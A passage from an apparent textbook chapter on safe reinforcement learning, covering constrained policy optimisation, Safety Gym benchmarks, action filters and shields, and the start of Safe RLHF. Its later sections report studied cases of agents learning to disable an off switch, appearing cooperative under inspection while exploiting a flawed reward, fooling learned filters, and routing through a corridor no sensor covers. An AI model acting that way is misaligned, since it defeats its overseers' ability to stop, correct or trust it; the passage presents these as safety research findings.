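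The approximations may produce a step that breaks the limits, so the program runs a line search, shortening the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence are both acceptable. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no step within the trust region would bring it back under, the program ignores reward and takes a recovery step, the largest step it can in the direction that reduces cost fastest.

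Suppose the delivery robot starts out crossing in 10% of runs, the program knows all averages exactly, and the line search shortens a step by a fifth each time. After successive updates, the robot crosses in 13.9%, 18.3%, 19.7% and 19.9% of runs. It approaches 20% without the endless cycle of Lagrangian training because the budget limits each update directly. A robot that starts at 50% needs four recovery steps, to 43%, 36%, 30% and 24%, before an update can meet the budget. In practice, the program estimates these averages from samples. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of a 20% crossing rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so CPO could easily accept a policy that crosses in 21% of runs.

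### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update satisfies

J_c(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε_c / (1 − γ)²

Each state has an average cost advantage A_c over the new policy's actions, and ε_c is the largest absolute value of that average across all states. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_c. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

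These factors are very large compared with the costs involved. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 can't exceed 100. An ε_c of 0.1 would allow an excess of 140, more than the agent could incur by doing harm at every step. With a budget of 10, the bound limits the total to less than 100 only if ε_c is below about 0.064, and guarantees an excess of at most 1 only if ε_c is below about 0.0007.

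The bound is loose because it allows for the worst effect of a change in the states the agent visits. A small change to an early decision could lead the agent to a region where every later step is costly, and the old policy's data might contain little about that region. The delivery robot makes only one decision, so its surrogate is exact.

The bound is still somewhat useful to designers. It compares each new policy with the budget rather than with the previous policy, so the permitted excess doesn't build up over many updates. For a given ε_c, cutting δ to a quarter halves the permitted excess, while raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 quadruples it.

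But designers can't use the bound to certify a policy. They don't know ε_c in advance, and it depends on the worst state. The KL limit is an average over states, so the policy can still change a great deal in a state the agent rarely visits. The proof also assumes the program solves the surrogate problem exactly, so it doesn't account for sampling error, the linear approximations or recovery steps.

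Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which adds a safety margin that grows with the distance from πₖ. It would keep every policy within the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. They give up this guarantee in CPO so that it learns faster. As a partial substitute, they add to each cost the predicted probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state.

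In their experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. The researchers used five random seeds for the simplest robot and ten for the others. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often went over or under it. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method learned to run at around update 350, and its cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Most of these cost figures include the added prediction, because CPO was limiting that combined quantity.

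The researchers argue that CPO avoids the need to choose a step size for the multiplier, but it still needed some tuning. On the more complex robots, a parameter used to estimate cost advantages led to unsafe steps, and the researchers chose its value after trying three.

### A first-order successor

In 2020, Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross proposed first-order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), a simpler method that keeps CPO's surrogates and its limit on movement. FOCOPS first finds the best new action probabilities and only then changes the network's parameters. These probabilities are proportional to

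πₖ(a|s) × exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / κ )

Ordinary gradient descent then trains the network to imitate them. FOCOPS doesn't need the matrix H, the line search or recovery steps, so it is easier to program and each update takes less computation.

In FOCOPS, the designers fix κ in advance, and the program adjusts λ gradually from the measured excess, as in Lagrangian training. For the delivery robot, each update shifts the log-odds of the fast route by (4 − λ)/κ. This is the same gradual update as in the previous section, so when the steps are small, the robot's use of the fast route oscillates around 20%. FOCOPS therefore loses CPO's main advantage, that each update accounts for the whole excess at once.

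### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made broader comparisons possible with simulated environments for measuring how well agents respect constraints while they learn. Ray and colleagues combined three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged robot called Doggo) with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) at two levels of difficulty, which gave 18 constrained environments, and included nine more without constraints. Obstacles and dangerous areas changed position at the start of each episode, so an agent couldn't memorise a safe route.

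Each step with an unsafe interaction incurred a cost of 1. An episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a cost budget of 25, so the agent could be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with unconstrained PPO set to 1. TRPO is the unconstrained trust-region method that CPO builds on.

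| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over budget | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had the same reward, costs and budget, and both used trust regions. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian but removed less than half of PPO's excess over the budget, while TRPO-Lagrangian removed almost all of it. A designer couldn't have predicted from the stated objective alone which behaviour the agent would learn.

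This reverses the 2017 result, although Joshua Achiam was a lead author of both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments were harder. They also left out the prediction of unsafe states that the 2017 paper had added to the cost. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in the earlier test CPO had nearly met its limit without the prediction. They tuned every algorithm by hand and caution that better settings might exist. Their summary tables don't give the spread over seeds, so small differences, such as that between the two Lagrangian methods, mean little.

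Results differed widely between robots, which the averages don't show. On Doggo, CPO's excess was 1.07 times that of unconstrained PPO, while PPO-Lagrangian almost met the budget but earned no reward. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its constraints below every agent that meets them, so a robot that stands still outranks one that does its job but goes slightly over budget. This ranking makes sense if the budget is a firm requirement, but it can make an algorithm that has learned nothing look successful.

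The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues prefer it to a count of violations because it also includes harm within the budget. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. This is the cancellation problem again, so the rate is most useful alongside a chart of cost over time.

### Newer benchmarks and the spread between runs

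Researchers have since moved to Safety Gym's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented as a unified benchmark. It includes all the original tasks, and Safety Gym is no longer maintained. Many of its developers also built OmniSafe, the library used for the ADRC tests in the previous section. A shared library lets researchers compare algorithms without writing each one from scratch, which reduces the chance that differences in programming affect the results.

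Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, tested several algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 5 million steps each. Their own method, SPOWL, plans three steps ahead using a learned model of the environment. It follows a plan only if it predicts that the plan will bring at least as much reward as the action of a separately trained, cautious policy, and no more cost. CVPO, which was also tested, learns from stored data as well as new data. The table shows the average results for the point robot, each followed by its spread. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO had a cost budget of 25, while SPOWL used a much stricter limit on predicted cost.

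| Task and algorithm | Final reward | Final cost | Cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 14.5 ± 0.6 | 19.7 ± 3.0 | 36.1 ± 2.0 |
| Goal, CPO | 19.2 ± 3.0 | 31.0 ± 5.8 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Goal, CVPO | 15.3 ± 6.4 | 22.9 ± 8.5 | 29.6 ± 1.8 |
| Goal, SPOWL | 26.9 ± 0.4 | 1.5 ± 1.1 | 13.3 ± 0.2 |
| Push, PPO-Lagrangian | 4.4 ± 2.7 | 24.2 ± 12.4 | 27.6 ± 1.6 |
| Push, CPO | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 25.4 ± 0.7 |
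| Push, CVPO | 10.4 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 9.8 | 25.3 ± 1.2 |
| Push, SPOWL | 18.7 ± 1.4 | 1.8 ± 2.5 | 10.3 ± 0.5 |
| Button, PPO-Lagrangian | 3.7 ± 2.5 | 33.6 ± 7.7 | 39.2 ± 2.7 |
| Button, CPO | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 22.8 ± 5.4 | 33.6 ± 1.2 |
| Button, CVPO | 10.1 ± 1.7 | 53.6 ± 26.5 | 35.8 ± 1.9 |
| Button, SPOWL | 10.0 ± 1.5 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | 26.9 ± 0.3 |

On the pushing task, the three algorithms with a budget of 25 finished with almost the same average cost, but CVPO earned more than four times as much reward as CPO. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost of 24.2 is within the budget, but its spread is 12.4, so a designer who trains one agent could easily get a policy that exceeds the budget.

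SPOWL's results also help to interpret the low rewards in these benchmarks. For the delivery robot, the best feasible reward is 6.8, so any shortfall is easy to see. Nobody knows the best feasible reward in Safety Gym, and an agent might earn little because the budget is demanding or because training has failed. SPOWL earned 18.7 on the pushing task at a cost of 1.8, so a budget of 25 allows at least that much reward, and the other three algorithms were far from the optimum. On Doggo's goal task, SPOWL earned 19.0 at a cost of 0.3, while PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO all earned 0. (The paper's text claims that these algorithms learned the Doggo task, which its own table contradicts.)

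CPO looks better here than it did in 2019. Its average final cost exceeded the budget of 25 on four of the seven tasks, but by about 1 or less on three of them, whereas PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget by 5 to 9 on three tasks. The point and car robots trained for only half as long as in the 2019 tests, and the software was different, so a ranking of algorithms seems to depend on the test conditions as well as on the algorithms. SPOWL's developers also ran the comparison themselves and had every reason to tune SPOWL well, and 5 million steps is a short time for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which learn only from new data.

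Latyshev and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 2. It met this budget on only two tasks and earned almost no reward on either. On the point robot's pushing task, tightening the budget from 25 to 2 cut the cost during training by more than half, but the final cost averaged 33.5 instead of 24.2. The spreads are too large to show that the stricter budget made the final policies more dangerous, but the results do show that lowering the budget was not enough to get safer behaviour.

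Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, compare a wider range of approaches. Their method, ALGD, uses a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. This policy can favour two separate actions, unlike a network that outputs only a mean and variance. ALGD trains it with an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty, as described in the previous section.

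Several Lagrangian methods earned high rewards on the harder button tasks and with the half-cheetah robot, but went well over the cost limit. A hard-constraint method, which tries to keep the agent within a set of states it has identified as safe, had low costs but also low rewards. ALGD met the limit on every task with competitive rewards. It needed both its diffusion policy and its squared penalty. The diffusion policy was unstable with the ordinary Lagrangian, and adding the squared penalty to a standard policy brought no consistent improvement.

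Cheng and colleagues also claim that the squared penalty leaves the best policy unchanged at the optimal multiplier. This doesn't hold for the delivery robot, because ALGD applies the penalty to the predicted cost of each action, not to the average cost. With an entropy bonus and a penalty weight both equal to 1, the multiplier that previously gave 20% crossings now gives about 16%, and it would have to be lower to restore 20%.

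An agent can meet the cost limit at the end of training and still do a lot of harm along the way. In the tests by Latyshev and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO averaged more than 25 units of cost per 1,000 training steps in 20 of the 21 combinations of algorithm and task. The exception was CPO on Doggo, where the agent never learned to do the task. SPOWL did better on most tasks but still exceeded that rate on four of the seven, and its developers acknowledge that it can be unsafe early in training. One reason for harm during training, which Ray and colleagues identified in 2019, is that algorithms that neither store past experience nor learn a model of the environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn to avoid them.

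## Blocking unsafe actions, and how the learner responds

Designers can add an action filter to prevent harm during and after training. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and blocks or replaces dangerous ones before the agent carries them out. With a reliable filter, an agent can begin training with random behaviour and still do no damage, because the filter enforces a limit on every run, as an almost-sure constraint does. But the filter also changes the experience the agent learns from, which affects what the agent does if the filter is later removed.

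### What a filter needs to know

The simplest filter is an action mask, which removes forbidden actions from the policy's options. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, write the probability that the agent carries out action a as

π(a|s) / Z if a is in C(s), and 0 otherwise

Here C(s) is the set of allowed actions in state s, and Z is the total probability the policy gives to them. Suppose a policy proposes the fast route with probability 0.7, the slow route with probability 0.2 and staying at the dock with probability 0.1. If a mask forbids the fast route, the robot takes the slow route with probability 2/3 and stays at the dock with probability 1/3.

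A mask needs only a list of allowed actions for each state, but whoever writes the list has to anticipate delayed harm. Forbidding a cart to drive into a wall won't prevent a crash if the cart is already moving too fast to stop.

A shield determines which actions to allow using a formal model with a finite number of states. The designers mark the unsafe states. A program then marks every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state. For example, if a cart at full speed needs two cells to stop, the designers mark the collision and the program marks "full speed, one cell from the wall", so the shield makes the cart brake in time.

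A shield's model has to include every transition that can happen, but not their probabilities. If it leaves out a wet floor that doubles the stopping distance, the shield's guarantee fails. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that shields use a simplified, finite version of the environment, while many other filters work directly with continuous quantities such as position and speed. Exact calculations of the safe region don't scale beyond six of these quantities, so for larger problems the researchers train neural networks to approximate the region.

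For continuous actions, designers can use a safety layer, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, define this projection as

the action u in the safe set that minimises ½ ‖u − u_proposed‖²

If the safe speed is at most 1 metre per second and the policy proposes 1.8, the layer picks the nearest safe speed and the robot drives at 1. The layer needs a formula for the safe actions in the current state, and its guarantee holds only if each of those actions leaves the agent a way to stay safe afterwards. Markgraf and colleagues also assume that the safe set is convex, so that there is only one nearest safe action. Without convexity there can be more than one. For example, with an obstacle straight ahead, passing on the left and passing on the right might be equally close to what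 the policy proposed.

Control barrier functions provide one such formula. The designers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it has to approach. With α = 2 per second, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 1 metre from the edge, but at only 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. If the condition always holds and the robot starts inside the safe region, it never leaves.

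A barrier filter needs the robot's equations of motion and accurate positions. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use one to keep several robots apart. If the controller sets each robot's velocity directly, some action always satisfies the filter's condition inside the safe region. If it sets only the acceleration, a robot can approach an obstacle too fast to stop in time, and there may be no action that satisfies the condition. The filter then has to allow a violation and keep it as small as possible.

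Accurate knowledge of the environment helps a filter a great deal but may not be enough to make every episode safe. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives a filter an exact simulator and tests it on policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The share of safe episodes rose in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one combination it rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, leaving about one episode in 12 unsafe.

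### Three ways to record a blocked crossing

Suppose a filter sends the delivery robot along the slow route whenever the policy proposes the fast one. Every run then has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0. The agent estimates the reward for each route and prefers the one with the higher estimate. When the filter blocks the fast route, the program has to credit the reward of 6 to either the fast route the policy proposed or the slow route the robot took.

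| What the program records | Estimate for fast | Estimate for slow | Behaviour without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | Starting value | 6 | Depends on the starting value |
| The proposed action | 6 | 6 | Either route |
| The proposed action, with a penalty of 1 for each intervention | 5 | 6 | Slow route |

If the program records the executed action, it logs every run as "slow, reward 6" and never updates the estimate for the fast route. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0 for that route will prefer the slow one, while an agent that starts with an estimate of 10, perhaps because it trained without a filter first, will propose the fast route forever. The two agents behave identically until someone removes the filter. In a neural network, the estimate for the blocked route is even harder to predict, because it also shifts whenever training changes the estimates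 for similar actions.

If the program records the proposed action, both routes appear to yield 6, so the agent's choice depends on how the program breaks ties. An agent that breaks ties at random would cross in half of its runs without the filter, which is 2.5 times the budget of 0.2.

The filter takes away the extra reward for crossing, which leaves the two routes tied, so any penalty above zero makes the agent prefer the slow route. Without a filter, the penalty had to exceed 4. But the penalised agent still hasn't learned that crossings are harmful. If it continues to explore and learn after the filter is removed, it will discover that the fast route earns a reward of 10 and switch to it.

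Designers could also enforce the original budget with a filter that allows each proposed crossing with probability 0.2. Proposing to cross would then earn 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 on average, and a robot that learns from its proposals would always propose it. The robot and filter together would behave exactly like the best feasible policy, but without the filter the robot would cross in every run.

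### Removing the filter after training

Markgraf and colleagues call it action aliasing when a filter turns several proposals into the same executed action. If the speed limit is 1, proposals of 1.5 and 3 have the same result, so a small change to either has no effect and gives training no signal to lower it. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which makes 3 worse than 1.5. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents with proportional penalties have often done better than agents with a constant penalty or none.

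Aliasing doesn't always prevent an agent from learning safer proposals. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an agent learned to plan the path of a drifting car while a filter corrected its plans. The filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later, and the agent learned faster than without a filter. The agent could also learn from episodes ending early when the car strayed too far from its path.

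Gadipudi and colleagues removed their filter after training because it needs the position and proposed action of every robot, and because its calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds with 20 robots, a third of the time available for each decision. They trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles while the filter prevented collisions, then tested the policies without it. Each row of the table averages 300 test episodes.

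| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| CBF-RL, with penalties for interventions | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| IQL with filter distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% |

SAC, a widely used algorithm, learns to predict the value of each action and favours those with the highest predicted values. Because the filter had blocked unsafe actions, SAC had no data on their consequences and overvalued them. IQL avoids this problem because it doesn't search for high-value actions outside its data. Its policy imitates the executed actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than expected.

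Robots trained with IQL still collided because the filter had kept them out of danger during training, so the training data had no examples of how to escape it. Filter distillation supplies these examples by generating states in which robots are about to collide, so no robot has to enter those states. It then computes the filter's action in each state and trains the policy to choose the same action.

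The penalties in CBF-RL worked much less well than the delivery robot example suggests. CBF-RL also penalises a robot for getting close to an obstacle, and every route through a crowded arena passes close to one. The method performed well with a single robot, which collided in at most 4% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound for robots whose velocity the policy sets directly. If an unfiltered policy never breaks the barrier condition by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With α = 2 and a margin of 10 centimetres, a robot can approach an obstacle up to 0.2 metres per second too fast without touching it. Errors don't accumulate, because the effect of each one fades over time. For the acceleration-controlled robots in the table, the proof leaves too little of the margin to be useful, so the researchers relied on tests.

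The distilled policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes across six settings when the robots sensed only nearby objects. This is strong evidence, but the true rate could still be about one collision in 600 episodes. Policies that saw the whole arena collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting, because the robots cut through narrow gaps where robots with local sensing waited. With 16 robots instead of three, the distilled policy collided in 7% of episodes, while SAC and IQL without distillation collided in every episode.

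### Keeping the filter, or adding one later

Designers who keep the filter in use don't need the policy to be safe on its own. Oh and colleagues prove that this approach need not reduce performance. They call an action safe if the agent can avoid failure forever after taking it, and they define a perfect filter as one that replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An agent trained with a perfect filter can still follow any safe policy, and it gains nothing by proposing unsafe actions because the filter replaces them. The best policy for the filtered environment, used with the same filter, therefore earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

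For the delivery robot, that reward is 6, compared with 6.8 under the average budget. The theorem shows that the filter reduces the reward no more than the rule it enforces requires, but the rule itself may reduce it substantially. The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium, using five random seeds. One filter simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can then reach a safe stop. It prevented every violation during training. The other filter relies on a neural network's estimate of what is safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or ordinary SAC. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained with CPO or SAC. The obstacles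 stayed in the same places in every episode, which made the tasks easier than those in the original Safety Gym. The first filter also depends on being able to stop safely, so it wouldn't work in the same form for an aircraft.

The filter has to be built before training begins or trained alongside the policy. *FAITH* (2026) trains the two together, with no safety term in the policy's reward. Its filter learns from stored experience that includes earlier unsafe moments, so the agent has to do some harm before the filter can prevent more.

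Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared training with a filter to adding the same filter afterwards. Two simulated four-legged robots each raced to the other's touchdown line, and a robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots trained and tested with the filter won 76.5% of their games and were safe in 90.0%. The table shows the results for robots trained without the filter.

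| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends after a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter made every method safer but hardly changed how often the robots won. In a second game, with one robot attacking and the other defending, it reduced the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. These policies had never experienced the filter's corrections, so they kept proposing actions that it overrode. The robots trained with the filter had learned tactics that rarely triggered it, but they still broke the safety rules in a tenth of their games because the filter was a learned approximation.

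Retraining isn't always practical, especially for large robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. In *CarryOn* (2026), adding a shield to one of these policies cut the share of episodes with a violation from 71.1% to 22.7%, but the share in which the robot completed its task without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%. The shield did better in a simpler test with a real robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When the researchers put an obstacle in its path, the robot completed the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 attempts with the shield and in none of the 20 without it.

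A filter's corrections can also take such a policy into situations its demonstrations didn't cover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found that a control barrier filter often pushed the robot into unfamiliar states from which it struggled to recover. A filter that slowed the robot down but kept it on its planned path achieved a 37% higher success rate in the same test. The barrier filter chose the safe action nearest to the proposed one, but the policy can't necessarily continue from that action.

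### When the agent can work around its filter

Suppose the delivery robot could reach a switch that turns off its filter. Oh and colleagues' theorem would no longer apply, because the filter could change over time. An agent that learns from its proposals would find that proposing the fast route yields 6 with the filter on and 10 with it off, so it would have a reason to use the switch.

Langlois and Everitt study such problems with a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a function P_A(a|π, s), which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. Because the function can depend on the whole policy and not just the proposed action, it can describe masks, human interventions, damaged motors, and even a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

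They compare four learning algorithms. Three of them estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action the agent carries out, by moving it towards

r + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

The three differ in how they estimate the value of the next state, and the fourth doesn't use these estimates at all:

- Q-learning uses the highest value of any action available in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
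- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually carries out next.
- Evolution strategies try many variations of the whole policy and keep those that earn the most reward.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent carries out the action it chose, and all four algorithms aim for the same optimal policy. They diverge when something changes the agent's actions. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa evaluate the future as if the agent will always carry out the actions it chooses. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future interventions, but not for the chance of an intervention in the current choice. Evolution strategies account for both, because they evaluate a policy only by the reward it earns in practice.

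The delivery robot can show all three responses with one more decision. Suppose it first chooses between two buildings. Building B always pays 5. Building A has the fast and slow routes, and a guard who stops nine out of ten attempted crossings and sends the robot back to its dock with a reward of 0. Ignoring discounting, the algorithms learn the following:

| Algorithm | Building | Route it proposes | Average reward |
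|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | A | Fast | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | B | None | 5 |
| Evolution strategies | A | Slow | 6 |

Every crossing the robot completes earns a reward of 10, and Q-learning attributes the guard's interventions to the action "return to dock", so it values the fast route at 10 and keeps proposing it. Empirical Sarsa also values the fast route at 10, but it has learned that entering building A leads to an average reward of only 1, so it goes to building B. Evolution strategies learn that proposing the slow route in building A earns the most reward.

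Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the environment without interventions. The proof requires the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. The agent can meet this requirement if a guard misses one crossing in ten, but not if a filter blocks every crossing. This is why the estimate for the fast route stayed at its starting value in the earlier example. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its equations have a solution, and sometimes they have none.

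### The off switch and the whisky

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a special case in 2016 under the name safe interruptibility. An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't teach it to avoid or seek them. They showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible when interruptions temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. Standard Sarsa is not, but a modified version is. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to interventions that depend on the agent's policy.

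They also tested the four algorithms on two small grid environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a test suite published by Jan Leike and colleagues in 2017. In Off-Switch, the agent has to reach a goal, but there is a 50% chance that a supervisor will permanently stop it on the way. The agent can prevent this by first going to a button that disables the off switch. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four cells by two and biased the random actions away from the goal.

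| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of these experiments. Its main text gives 15 training runs per algorithm and 100 million steps, while its appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps each. The appendix also reports the same final behaviour in every run, but the main text notes that individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in Off-Switch, probably because of its fixed learning rate.

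No algorithm did what a designer would want in both environments. An agent that ignores changes to its actions has no reason to disable the off switch or to avoid the whisky. An agent that accounts for them avoids the whisky but also disables the switch. Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference lay in whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about the best possible policy, as Q-learning does. This explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy but behaves like Q-learning.

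Designers can get both cases right by choosing which action the program records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, the stumbling becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. If the program records the executed action in Off-Switch, the supervisor's interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns. Designers have to know in advance which changes to its actions the agent should take into account. The method also works only when a change depends on the agent's choice in the current state, so it can't handle a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

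In another experiment with a simulated supervisor, an agent trained with evolution strategies learned to appear cooperative under inspection while exploiting a flawed reward elsewhere. An agent can also learn to defeat a filter. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

These results come from small problems where the program can store a separate value for every action, and they may not apply to the algorithms used for larger agents. REINFORCE, a simple relative of PPO, behaved differently from all four algorithms in a further test. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

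Even when an algorithm ignores its filter, removing the filter may be unsafe. Q-learning learns the best policy for an environment without interventions, which for the delivery robot is to take the fast route every time. If the filter lets through enough crossings for the agent to learn this policy, the agent has no reason to disable the filter, but it will cross the corridor in every run if someone else does.

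## When the reward and cost are learned or mismeasured

The delivery robot's budget of 0.2 limits real crossings only if something records every crossing. Suppose that a sensor in the corridor misses half of them at random, and that the training program takes its costs from the sensor. If the robot uses the fast route in a fraction p of its runs, then

measured cost = 0.5p ≤ 0.2

true cost = p

The best policy under the measured cost has p = 0.4. It earns 7.6 instead of 6.8. Its true cost is twice the budget, but its measured cost is exactly 0.2, so the robot appears to the designers to meet its constraint.

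If the robot is trained to a budget of 0.2 recorded crossings per run and its sensor detects a share q of crossings, it crosses in 0.2/q of its runs, or in all of them if q is 0.2 or less. Missed crossings don't count towards the budget, so the robot crosses more often until the recorded ones use it up or it crosses in every run. A fixed penalty can leave a margin for error. If the sensor detects half of all crossings, a penalty of 10 per recorded crossing averages 5 per real crossing. That is more than the 4 that a crossing adds to the reward, so the robot never crosses. A penalty of 4.1 averages only 2.05 per real crossing, so the robot always crosses.

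False alarms have the opposite effect. If the sensor catches every crossing but also reports a crossing in 10% of the runs on the slow route, the measured cost is 0.1 + 0.9p, and the robot can cross in only 11% of runs. If the false-alarm rate on the slow route is 25%, no policy meets the budget, and the multiplier rises without limit.

Designers who know that the sensor misses half of the crossings can set the measured budget to 0.1, which brings the robot back to crossing in 20% of runs. If they know only that the sensor catches between 40% and 60% of crossings, they can plan for the worst case with a measured budget of 0.08. The robot then crosses in 13% to 20% of runs.

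These corrections work only if the errors don't depend on the robot's choices. Suppose there are two equally fast corridors and the sensor covers only one. In a test before training, with crossings split evenly between the corridors, the sensor would catch half of them. Training then leads the robot to use the uncovered corridor in every run, so each run has a measured cost of 0 and a true cost of 1. Lowering the budget wouldn't help, because a measured cost of 0 satisfies any budget.

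Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. No sensor can detect a harmful answer, so people judge a sample of answers, and a neural network trained on their judgements scores the rest.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats the language model as a policy, the user's prompt as the state and the response as the action. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Most methods assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model:

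P(people prefer A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If response A scores 1 point more than response B, people prefer A 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead raises this to 95%. Once the reward model fits the comparisons, an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to write responses with high scores. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to its starting version.

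The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so scores that were all 5 higher would fit the comparisons equally well. This doesn't matter for a reward to maximise, but it does for a cost with a limit, because "at most 0" has no meaning until someone decides which responses score 0.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a constraint to this procedure. They describe their method as the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

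1. Crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as financial crime, self-harm and violations of privacy. The workers then compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins the first comparison and a refusal wins the second.
2. A reward model R learns from the comparisons of helpfulness.
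3. A cost model C learns from the comparisons of harmlessness, with higher scores for more harmful responses. It also learns from the safety labels, which push the scores of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it. This is equivalent to comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the border, and it gives the scale its zero.
4. PPO trains the language model on both scores, with a multiplier that adjusts itself.

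The researchers first write the constraint as a limit on every response:

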